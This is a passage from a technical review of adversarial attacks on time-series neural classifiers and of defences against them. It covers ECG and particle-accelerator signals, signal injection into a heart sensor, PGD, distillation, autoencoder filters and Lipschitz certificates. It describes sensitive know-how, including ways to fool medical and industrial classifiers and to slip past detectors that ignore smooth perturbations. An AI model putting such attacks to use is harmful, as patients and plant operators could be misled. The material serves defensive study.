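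Convolutional classifiers of heart signals are vulnerable even without jagged noise. Han and colleagues build their perturbations by averaging values between −ε and ε. The averages stay in that range, so every perturbation they allow also meets the per-step limit. The best attack under that limit alone must therefore do at least as well as theirs.

Requiring perturbations to be smooth weakens two explanations of the vulnerability. The five smoothing kernels together remove about 96% of a perturbation that alternates at every step, so a dilated network's possible weakness to alternating noise would hardly matter. Smoothness also weakens the argument from input length. If the attacker has to change m neighbouring steps together, the first-order estimate for random gradients falls from ε·√T to about ε·√(T/m). For a 140-step heartbeat with m = 10, the square root falls from 11.8 to 3.7. Sampling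 the same heartbeat twice as finely doubles both T and m, so it no longer helps the attacker, though a longer recording still does.

*Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) uses the smoothed attack alongside PGD, with the same kernels. Running both attacks on a TCN would show whether its apparent weakness depends on jagged noise.

### Limits on statistical features

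Belkhouja and Doppa call their method TSA-STAT. It limits the change in summary features, such as the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the extremes are). For each feature S_i, the altered series must satisfy

|S_i(X′) − S_i(X)| ≤ ε_i.

The attack builds X′ from powers of the original values,

X′ = a₀ + a₁·X + a₂·X² + …,

with separate coefficients for each time step and channel. Gradient descent chooses coefficients that raise the target label's score while keeping the features close to their original values.

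Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that polynomial transformations of a time series can reach more adversarial examples than additive perturbations can. This can't be right for a single series, since any altered series X′ equals the original X plus the difference X′ − X. A polynomial can help when the attacker applies the same coefficients to many series, because the change then depends on each series' values.

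A larger problem is that the features named above ignore the order of the values. The series (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have the same mean, standard deviation and kurtosis, so a limit on these features would let an attack change one into the other, although the first oscillates twice as fast. A per-step limit of 0.1 already keeps the mean and standard deviation within 0.1 of their original values. Belkhouja and Doppa report that TSA-STAT fools networks more effectively than earlier attacks, but an attack with this much freedom should succeed often. Unless the features include some that depend on order, its success is weak evidence that small changes are dangerous.

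TSA-STAT also comes with a certificate, a calculated bound δ within which the label is supposed to stay the same. For a bound on the mean, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise with a chosen nonzero mean to the series many times, and record how often the network gives each label.
2. Do the same with noise whose mean is zero.
3. If the two runs have different most common labels, issue no certificate.
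4. If the first run always gives the same label, return the size of the chosen mean as δ.
5. Otherwise, calculate δ from p₁ and p₂, the shares of the two most common labels in the first run.

The formula in the last step is

δ² = max over α of (2/(α·s)) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·M)),

where s depends on the spread of the noise and M is the power mean of p₁ and p₂ with exponent 1 − α. As α approaches 1, M becomes √(p₁·p₂). The logarithmic term is then 0.51 for shares of 90% and 10%, but only 0.02 for 60% and 40%. Since δ is the square root, the clearer majority gives a bound about five times as large.

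The stated guarantee covers every series whose features are close enough to those of X. If the mean is the only feature, no useful classifier of z-normalised data could satisfy this guarantee, because all such series have a mean of zero and certifying one would require the network to give them all the same label. The procedure tests only random noise with a shifted mean, so its result is better read as evidence about that kind of noise. Even for that noise, agreement in a finite number of trials cannot rule out a rare harmful change.

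### Dynamic time warping as the distance

Dynamic time warping (DTW) addresses the other half of the objection by letting one series stretch or pause relative to the other before comparing them. It fills a table in which C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i values of X with the first j values of Z:

C(i, j) = d(x_i, z_j) + min(above, left, diagonal).

The brackets hold three neighbouring entries: the one above, the one to the left, and the one diagonally between them. The distance is the table's last entry. Take the earlier series X = (0, 1, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 1, 0), and let d be the squared difference:

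| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 1 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The path with the smallest total distance matches x₁ with both z₁ and z₂, x₂ with z₃, and both x₃ and x₄ with z₄. The two values in each pair are equal, so the DTW distance is 0. The path along the diagonal of the table gives the squared Euclidean distance, which is 2.

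The diagonal is one of the paths DTW compares to find the smallest distance, so the DTW distance is never larger than the squared Euclidean distance. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude that a DTW limit allows every change that a Euclidean limit of the same size allows, and more. DTW therefore still permits jagged noise, though they count the wider range of changes as an advantage. A per-step limit of 0.1 on a 140-step heartbeat keeps the squared Euclidean distance, and therefore the DTW distance, to at most 140 · 0.01 = 1.4. Every attack that succeeds under that per-step limit also succeeds under a DTW limit of 1.4. The reverse doesn't hold, so a network could resist the per-step attack and still fail when the timing changes.

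Computing DTW during an attack is slow because the table has T² entries. *ECGadv* measured about 12 seconds per attack step with a differentiable version of DTW, compared with 0.05 seconds with Euclidean distance. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this by picking a random path P at the start and keeping the distance along it small. The DTW distance can't exceed the distance along P, because DTW uses the path with the smallest distance. They also reward a large distance along the diagonal, which steers the attack towards changes that a Euclidean attack would miss.

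With full access to ordinary one-dimensional convolutional networks, the attack produced the chosen label for every series in the datasets tested. But the printed algorithm penalises the distance without limiting it, so this success rate isn't comparable with results at a fixed ε. The researchers also had to exclude alignment paths far from the diagonal because these gave series that no longer resembled the original, so a small DTW distance doesn't guarantee a harmless change.

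Whether a shift in timing is harmless depends on the task. The cardiologists in *ECGadv* judged rhythm from the intervals between peaks, so moving one beat could change the correct label. For a task where timing doesn't matter, limiting perturbations by DTW distance could reverse the earlier argument that shift invariance is a weakness. A TCN that averages over time might look less robust than one with a last-step read-out under a limit on the change at each time step, but more robust under a limit on DTW distance.

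### Injecting signals into a heart sensor

A physical attack faces its own limits, whichever distance measure the researcher uses. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) added signals to the output of a heart sensor while it recorded a healthy volunteer. They tried to make a convolutional network that labels individual heartbeats misclassify normal beats as one of two kinds of premature beat.

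Because the attackers couldn't compute a perturbation for a heartbeat that was still arriving, they prepared one short pattern for each target label and trained it to work on any type of beat, at any position within the beat. The pattern also had to pass through a filter that keeps only frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz, and be small enough that the software didn't count an extra heartbeat. During the attack, a device read five seconds of the signal, measured its rhythm and height, and sent out five seconds of copies of the pattern, scaled to match.

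In simulation, the patterns succeeded on 65.4% of beats for one target label and 56.2% for the other. With real hardware, they produced only about five and three extra premature beats, respectively, in 40 injections, averaged over ten two-minute trials. Both hardware figures are uncertain because the network mislabelled about 12 normal beats per trial without any attack. Ono and colleagues suggest that hardware noise, changes in heart rate and patterns landing on a peak may explain the shortfall.

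The patterns reached 19% and 40% of the range of a heartbeat scaled from 0 to 1, and the researchers say a specialist would notice them. The attack required knowledge of the network's weights, so the researchers consider hospital staff the most likely attackers.

*ECGadv* simulated a similar attack with unknown timing and filtering. For every pair of labels, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on recordings that hadn't been used to build the perturbation. The perturbations lasted 30 seconds, and the method set both a minimum and a maximum size for them. The hardware results suggest that such simulations can greatly overstate what an attacker could achieve at the sensor, although the two attacks differ too much to compare directly.

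### Plausible noise at a particle accelerator

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, derived their limit from the noise in a working system. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber, a process called channeling. To find the right angle, operators rotate a crystal while two monitors record particle losses. A one-dimensional convolutional network with two convolutional layers and an averaging read-out labels each window of the two signals as channeling, partial well (a weaker, unwanted effect) or no channeling.

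Fluctuations in the beam reach both monitors, while electronic noise affects each one separately. The limit on the change at step t in channel c reflects this:

δ(t, c) = σ_c · (0.10·u(t) + 0.02·v(t, c)).

Here σ_c is the channel's standard deviation, and the attacker chooses u and v between −1 and 1. Each value can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the changes in the two channels can differ by at most 0.04. An ordinary limit of 0.12 on each value would allow a difference of 0.24. The researchers chose these sizes after measuring the noise in normal recordings. They don't require a single window's perturbation to be smooth, which is reasonable because electronic noise is jagged.

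The software z-normalises each window and then adds zeros in front to make it 630 steps long. Changing the network's input directly can therefore produce a series that no recording could have generated, as in the earlier FGSM example, where the altered series no longer has a mean of 0. Normalising such a series again sometimes undoes the attack.

Fink and colleagues checked each attack by passing its result through the complete software. These are the shares of 296 test windows whose label PGD failed to change, using two attack libraries:

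| Attack | Library | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model of noise and software | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full model of noise and software | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Normalisation statistics held fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Changes allowed in the padding | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary limit, software included | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary limit, software ignored | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

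Most of the apparent successes of an attack that ignored the software disappeared in the check. Without the check, that attack would have made the network look almost defenceless. With the software included and the same library, the label stayed the same in 79.4% of windows under the structured limit and 66.9% under the ordinary one. The check seems to cover the padding and the total change in each channel but not the link between channels, because checking that link would have removed some of the ordinary attack's successes.

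The network is still vulnerable to plausible noise, because PGD changed about a fifth of the labels. When the researchers doubled the budget, only 39.2% of labels stayed the same. Results computed on a network's normalised or padded input, including the attack on gesture recordings that altered only the padding, need the same check before anyone applies them to a deployed system.

Operators look at the trend across many windows, so a single wrong label might do little harm. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for one perturbation of a whole recording that would cause errors in windows 190 to 205. Neighbouring windows share all but one time step, so the change to each shared step had to be the same in every window that contained it. The attack changed the label from channeling to partial well in all of these windows and left the rest of the recording visually unchanged. An operator misled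 in this way could miss the correct angle and have to repeat the scan. The demonstration used only one recording, and the attacker could see all of it in advance.

### Overlapping windows and live signals

A network that processes a live signal receives each value many times as its window moves forward. Most attacks treat the windows as separate series, so they may raise a value in one window and lower the same value in the next, which is impossible in a real signal.

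*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires a value that appears in several windows to be changed by the same amount in each. The attack adds up the value's gradients from all those windows and uses the sum to set the change. If three windows give gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, and ε is the largest change allowed, separate changes could raise the total loss by 1.1·ε, but a single shared change could raise it by only 0.3·ε.

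The researchers tested four forecasting networks that use the last 96 values to predict the next 96, and allowed each value to change by up to 10%. Averaged over the networks, their attack raised the squared error by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best competing method raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. However, they had adapted the competing methods by picking one window's change at random for each time step, which is a weak way to meet the constraint. On the one convolutional network, which isn't a TCN, their attack raised the error by 14% to 24%.

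The constraint can greatly weaken the argument from input length. In the earlier example, an attacker could shift a 100-step linear score by 0.5. If the signs of the weights are random and the attacker wants to shift the score in the same direction for 16 successive windows, a shared perturbation shifts each window's score by only about a fifth as much. Over a run much longer than the window, the average shift no longer grows with the window's length. The shift may shrink less in a trained network, where neighbouring weights are often similar and the gradients change with the signal. The CERN attack still caused 16 errors in a row.

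A live attacker also has to choose each change before seeing what comes next. The attack by Su and colleagues keeps its changes consistent, but it uses gradients from later windows and the true future values, so it isn't a live attack. Fink and colleagues describe a stricter case in which the attacker has already fooled one window and can alter only the newest value of the next. Patterns prepared in advance, like those of Ono and colleagues, don't require seeing ahead, but they were much less effective on real hardware.

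With a causal network, the attacker can compute how the newest value affects the current label, but not how it will affect later labels, because those also depend on values that haven't arrived yet. In the rough calculation that included shortcuts, the newest step accounted for 17% of the squared gradients of the three-level TCN with k = 3 before training. Changing only that step would have about 9% of the first-order effect of changing all 29 steps in the receptive field.

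An attacker who keeps altering values as they arrive eventually changes every value in the receptive field. The effects also continue after the tampering stops. If a TCN labels a live signal at every step from its latest output, ten consecutive altered values can affect up to 38 successive labels when R = 29.

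## What defences have achieved

If training, filtering or a limit on the weights could make a TCN robust, engineers could keep the architecture whatever makes it vulnerable. The most direct evidence comes from the chemical-plant study, where Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and one combination. They tuned the settings on the TCN because it ran fastest, then applied the same defences to the GRU and the MLP.

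### Defending the chemical-plant TCN

Adversarial training adds attacked windows to the training data. For a window x with label y and an attacked copy x′, the network f learns by reducing

loss(f(x), y) + λ · loss(f(x′), y),

where λ sets the weight of the attacked copy. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used equal amounts of clean and attacked data. In their final version, PGD made the attacked copies, with a budget drawn at random from 0.015 to 0.3 for each window. The TCN's clean accuracy fell from 90% to 77%.

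An autoencoder can filter the input before it reaches the network. The researchers trained a simple one to reconstruct windows from noisy copies. With this filter in front of the existing TCN, clean accuracy was 75%. Retraining the TCN on the filter's output raised it to 77%.

Quantisation rounds every sensor value to one of a fixed number of levels, so some small changes disappear. After retraining on rounded data, the TCN had a clean accuracy of 76% with 4 levels, 82% with 32 and 90% with 256. The researchers chose 32 as a compromise between accuracy and protection.

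Gradient regularisation trains the network to react less to small changes. Let z be the window after a step of length h in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The training loss then includes a penalty proportional to

‖f(z) − f(x)‖₂² / h²,

which measures how steeply the output changes in that direction. The researchers used h = 0.001.

As a defence, distillation trains a student network on the original network's probabilities, softened by a temperature τ:

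p_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ),

where s_i is the score for label i. The usual formula has τ = 1. The researchers used τ = 100, which makes the probabilities nearly equal unless the scores are very far apart.

Combining FGSM training at ε = 0.1 with rounding to 256 levels gave a clean accuracy of 89%. With 32 levels, it was only 79%.

The table gives the TCN's accuracy under the most damaging of the six attacks at each budget. The clean figures marked "about" are estimates from accuracy under the weakest random noise.

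| Defence | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 | Strongest attack at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 31% | 19% | Carlini–Wagner |
| PGD training | 77% | 76% | 75% | 72% | Carlini–Wagner |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 66% | 53% | Surrogate FGSM |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 82% | 70% | 39% | 29% | FGSM |
| Gradient regularisation | about 79% | 75% | 22% | 5% | Carlini–Wagner |
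| Distillation | about 91% | 46% | 32% | 23% | Carlini–Wagner |
| FGSM training, 256 levels | 89% | 70% | 48% | 42% | PGD |

PGD training is the only defence that remains effective across the whole range. It lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. At ε = 0.15 it raises accuracy on attacked windows by 44 points. If all errors are equally serious, this gain outweighs the loss once an attacker alters more than about 23% of windows. The combination raises accuracy on attacked windows by 17 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1, so its threshold is about 6%.

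Pozdnyakov and colleagues recommend the combination for its average performance across attacks. At ε = 0.03 it averages 81%, compared with 77% for PGD training. But an attacker can choose the most effective attack, and PGD reduces the combination's performance to 48% at ε = 0.15.

PGD training also nearly removed the differences between architectures. At ε = 0.15, the TCN, GRU and MLP all kept 75% accuracy under the strongest attack. At 0.30 they kept 71% to 72%, far more than without a defence. All three networks may have failed on the same windows, because no architecture could robustly classify windows in which two states of the plant differ by less than the attacker can change.

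Fink and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning also improved the robustness of their CERN network by up to 18.6%.

### Why training at one budget failed

Clean accuracy stayed at 90% after FGSM training at ε = 0.1, but the network remained vulnerable to attacks at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2. The failure at 0.2 is unsurprising, because the training data contained no changes that large. The failure at 0.05 shows that the network had learned to handle only the particular changes in its training data, since a network that resisted every change of up to 0.1 would also have resisted these smaller ones.

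FGSM changes almost every one of the 1,664 values in a window by exactly ε. A network may learn to recognise that pattern without becoming less sensitive to other changes. Drawing the FGSM budget at random removes this shortcut, and clean accuracy then fell to 78%. PGD training at the single budget of 0.1 also gave 78%, perhaps because PGD changes many values by less than the full budget. Clean accuracy fell only when the training attacks became more varied.

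The combined defence, which also uses FGSM training at 0.1, has a similar problem. Its accuracy under the surrogate attack rises from 70% at ε = 0.03 to 74% at 0.12 and above. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation budget ε, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation.

### Defences that mislead the attack

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it can hide gradients that are useful to an attacker without removing harmful changes. Suppose the levels are 0.2 apart and a reading is 0.06, which rounds to 0. Adding 0.03 has no effect. Adding 0.05 brings the reading to 0.11, which rounds to 0.2, so the network's input changes by four times as much as the attacker changed the reading.

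At ε = 0.30, the quantised TCN is 81% accurate under DeepFool, 71% under Carlini–Wagner, 45% under random noise of the same size and 29% under FGSM. Rounding can easily erase the minimal changes that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for. An adapted attack would keep the rounding when testing a perturbation but ignore it when computing the gradient. It could also concentrate on readings close to a rounding boundary. Such an attack might reduce accuracy below 29%.

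Distillation can hide gradients in another way, because the student usually trains at the teacher's high temperature but classifies at τ = 1. For two labels to have probabilities of 95% and 5% at τ = 100, their scores must differ by about 294. At τ = 1, the same scores give the second label a probability of about 10^−128, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then also becomes zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the input.

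The distilled TCN's results fit this explanation. At ε = 0.30, its accuracy is 87% under FGSM and 81% under PGD, but 42% under random noise and 26% under FGSM perturbations from the surrogate. The surrogate attack damages the distilled network more than the undefended one at every budget. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient masking technique. An attacker who knows the network was distilled can divide the scores by 100 before computing gradients, or attack the scores directly.

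Gradient regularisation fails for a different reason. Its penalty covers only a step of length 0.001, while changing all 1,664 values by 0.03 moves the window a Euclidean distance of about 1.2, so the network can be flat close to the training data and steep further away. Regularisation did raise accuracy under random noise at ε = 0.15 from 47% to 78%, so it may still suit a plant with unreliable sensors.

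### Random alterations and averaging

In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Yi Han tests defences that need less computation on InceptionTime and ResNet18. Each defence alters a series before it enters the network, both in training and in use. Two add random noise, one sets about half the values to zero, one blanks out short stretches, and one smooths the series. "Shuffle Defence" picks one of these five alterations, or none, at random each time. "Average Defence" trains six networks, one for each alteration and one without any, and averages their outputs.

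The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, SWAP and a smooth gradient attack, all limited to changes of 0.1. InceptionTime's results are averages over the 128 UCR datasets, and ResNet18's cover a smaller selection. "Attacked" means the lowest average accuracy under any of the six:

| Defence | InceptionTime, clean | InceptionTime, attacked | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
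| None | 82.3% | 43.7% | 80.7% | 48.9% |
| PGD training | 80.7% | 50.9% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Distillation | 80.8% | 45.7% | 79.5% | 45.6% |
| Shuffle Defence | 62.1% | 53.2% | 61.8% | 47.7% |
| Average Defence | 83.9% | 54.3% | 85.6% | 66.3% |

Average Defence improved clean accuracy and beat PGD training on both networks. On InceptionTime, it took 29% as long to train. Some of its advantage under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy. On ResNet18, PGD training kept 80% of its clean accuracy under the strongest attack, while Average Defence kept 77%.

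The PGD baseline may also have been weak. Its training perturbations came from 40 PGD steps. If each step was 0.0005, as in the test attack, they could change a value by only about 0.02, a fifth of the test budget. That might explain why PGD training lowered InceptionTime's clean accuracy by under 2 points and raised its accuracy under attack by only 7.

The attacks used the networks' gradients, but Han describes none that averages gradients over many random alterations. If a defence blanks a random half of the values each time, a gradient from one draw covers only half the values. The next draw blanks half of those, so about a quarter of the perturbation takes effect. If the attacker averages over ten draws, nearly every value has a gradient, and about half the perturbation takes effect. Iterative attacks get part of this benefit if the alteration changes between steps. Testing an attack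 that averages gradients would show how much of the measured robustness remains.

On InceptionTime, distillation helped against Carlini–Wagner and SWAP but did little against FGSM and PGD, the opposite of the pattern on the TCN. The temperature was 10 for InceptionTime and 100 for the TCN, and the attack code also differed.

### Detecting attacks and choosing another network

*ReLATE+* describes a system that selects a network to suit the data and the suspected attack. The system uses Fourier and wavelet transforms to look for unusual frequencies in the incoming series, then classifies the type of attack. It then finds the most similar dataset in a stored collection, trains the three networks that did best on that dataset under comparable attacks, and keeps the best one. The 14 candidate networks include the TCN of Bai and colleagues.

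The tests ran seven attacks on six multichannel datasets, with ε = 0.1 for the attacks that have an adjustable budget. When an attack covered the whole dataset, it succeeded only 1.9 percentage points more often against the selected network than against the best of all 14, and 16.3 points more often against a randomly chosen network than against the selected one. But even the best available network may be vulnerable. On the gesture dataset UWave, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against the selected network. The published comparison doesn't report the TCN separately.

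Detection worked well at ε = 0.1, where the wavelet method flagged 90% to 93% of series attacked with FGSM and its iterative variants. At ε = 0.01, it flagged only 43% to 45%, and the Fourier method flagged 54% to 58%. The Fourier method also flagged every series in one clean dataset. The system treats a batch as clean if it flags fewer than 13% of the series, so an attacker who alters one series in twenty could go undetected. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Smooth perturbations like those used on heart recordings would be an obvious test, because the detector relies on unusual frequencies.

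### Filtering when the attacker knows about the filter

*ADS Guard* (Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun, 2026) uses an autoencoder to protect systems that detect whether a room is occupied from 20 time steps of readings such as temperature, light and carbon dioxide. The autoencoder compresses each window to 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. It is trained on clean windows and on copies altered by running FGSM against a separate LSTM, with a penalty when a window and its altered copy compress to dissimilar numbers. The same autoencoder can then filter the input to several classifiers, which do not need retraining.

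They tested it with five networks, including an ordinary one-dimensional CNN. Crucially, they also ran attacks that computed gradients through the filter and classifier together. For the CNN, accuracies under PGD were:

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | PGD, no defence | Filter unknown to attacker | Filter known to attacker | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Occupancy, ε = 0.3 | 90.4% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 82.2% | 93.9% |
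| Room Occupancy, ε = 0.3 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 97.2% |
| Building59, ε = 0.2 | 57.8% | 35.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% | 46.3% |

When the attacker knows about the filter, it helps the CNN on only one of the three datasets. On Room Occupancy, the CNN's accuracy under attack is 7 points lower with the filter than without it. Across all five networks, the filter reduces accuracy in 4 of 15 cases.

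Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the filter is competitive with PGD training, but that comparison uses attacks that ignore the filter. Under the attacks that account for it, PGD training does better in all 15 cases. The PGD results also call for some caution, because on UCI Occupancy the PGD-trained CNN is more accurate under attack than the ordinary CNN is on clean data. Either the training helped in other ways or the attack was weak.

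### Guarantees from Lipschitz bounds

Each of these results could change if someone finds a stronger attack. A Lipschitz bound instead limits the effect of every possible change. A network f, which turns a series into a list of scores, has a Lipschitz bound γ if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ γ · ‖x − x′‖₂

for any two series x and x′.

Together with the margin m, the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, the bound gives a certified radius. For the lead to vanish, the two scores have to move towards each other by m in total. The smallest way to do this in Euclidean terms is to move each score by m/2, a total change of m/√2. The label therefore can't change as long as

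‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · γ).

With m = 3 and γ = 10, the radius is 3/14.1 ≈ 0.21. If an attacker can change every value of a 140-step heartbeat, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.21/√140 ≈ 0.018 per step. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, whereas TSA-STAT's certificate tests only particular random noise.

A low bound alone doesn't make a network robust. Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both γ and the margin by 10, so the radius stays the same.

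### Treating a convolution as a causal system

Multiplying the layers' maximum gains often overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, γ, because one layer may weaken the changes that another amplifies. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) gives a tighter bound by analysing the layers together.

They describe each convolution as a system that moves through the series one step at a time and stores a few recent inputs. With a kernel of length 3, the stored state at step t is (x(t − 2), x(t − 1)), and the output before the activation is

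f(2)·x(t − 2) + f(1)·x(t − 1) + f(0)·x(t) + bias.

The system then drops x(t − 2) and stores x(t). The zeros in front of the series correspond to an empty state at the start. This description requires a causal convolution, as in a TCN, but an ordinary centred convolution also fits if the time steps are renumbered. The same rule applies at every step, so the calculation doesn't get larger as the series gets longer.

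To find the bound, the method compares two series passing through the same layer. It assigns an "energy" to the difference between their stored states. The energy starts at zero, can never be negative, and can grow at each step by at most

(a constant · squared input difference) − (squared output difference).

Adding this up over all steps shows that the total squared output difference can't exceed the constant times the total squared input difference. The full method replaces the constant with matrices that carry information about each channel from layer to layer. Rectified linear units fit the scheme because they never enlarge a difference or reverse its sign. A solver then searches for the smallest γ that satisfies the conditions for every layer.

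The earlier pair of linear kernels shows that calculating a bound for both layers jointly can give a tighter result than multiplying their separate gains. The averaging kernel (½, ½) and the difference kernel (½, −½) each have a maximum gain of 1, so the product is 1, but applied in sequence they have a maximum gain of only 0.5. With a dilation of 2 in the second layer, the product is still 1, but the true maximum rises to 0.77. A joint bound could therefore reflect an effect of dilation that doesn't change the product of gains.

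### What constrained networks achieved

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, build the limit into training. Their method uses a formula that turns unrestricted numbers into weights that always satisfy the bound. In its simplest form, any number q gives

u = (1 − q²)/(1 + q²) and v = 2q/(1 + q²),

and u² + v² is always 1. For q = 0.5, u is 0.6 and v is 0.8. Since v can never exceed 1, training can adjust q freely while a weight based on v stays within its limit. The full method does the same with matrices.

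The researchers trained networks on about 13,000 heartbeats in five classes and tested them on about the same number. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind. The lower estimate is the greatest sensitivity the researchers found by trial, so the true sensitivity lies between it and the proven upper bound.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Proven bound | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
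| Ordinary | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| Weight penalty, weaker | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 |
| Weight penalty, stronger | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| Limit of 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Limit of 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Limit of 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

A limit of 50 cut the proven bound by more than two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights gave a similar bound but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Under a Euclidean PGD attack, the networks with limits of 10 and 50 lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary and penalised ones. However, Pauli and colleagues report no certified radii. Without the margins, the bounds don't show how many heartbeats have a useful guarantee.

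*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) limits how much a change in input can change the output, but only in the last part of a residual network. Each unit there outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a set of stored values, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output. The paper combines this with adversarial training and a method that suppresses unreliable channels. It reports a score of 91.03% on heartbeats under PGD, calculated as clean accuracy multiplied by average accuracy over budgets up to 0.3. The average under attack must therefore be at least 91%, since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the network as a whole has no robustness guarantee, because the earlier layers are unconstrained and can amplify a small change before it reaches the last part.

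### Extending the guarantee to a TCN

The two methods of Pauli and colleagues cover plain chains of convolutions that read neighbouring values, without dilation or residual connections.

Dilation looks like the easier of the two to add. A dilated kernel is an ordinary kernel with zeros between its weights, so the calculation for a trained network could handle it with a longer stored state. For the heartbeat TCN's last level, with k = 11 and d = 4, the state would hold 40 earlier values per channel instead of 10. The constrained training method would need more work, because its formula doesn't keep those zeros fixed.

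With residual connections, a network's Lipschitz bound can't be found just by multiplying the bounds of its layers. If the convolutional part of a block has bound L, the whole block, including the shortcut, has a bound of at most 1 + L. Multiplying the block bounds for three blocks with L = 1 gives 2³ = 8, even if the network is much less sensitive than that. A useful guarantee would probably need a joint calculation that includes the shortcuts.

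The read-out also affects how such a guarantee scales with series length. Suppose the convolutional part of a TCN has Lipschitz bound γ and takes a one-channel series of length T. If each step can change by at most ε, the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of at most ε·√T, so the features over all steps can change by at most γ·ε·√T. Pauli and colleagues prove that averaging n values has a Lipschitz bound of 1/√n. Averaging over all T steps therefore cancels the factor √T, and the averaged features can change by at most γ·ε, regardless of T. For a last-step read-out, the limit is γ·ε·√min(T, R), which is 7.8 times as large when T = 140, R = 61 and γ is the same, although training could give the averaging network a larger γ.
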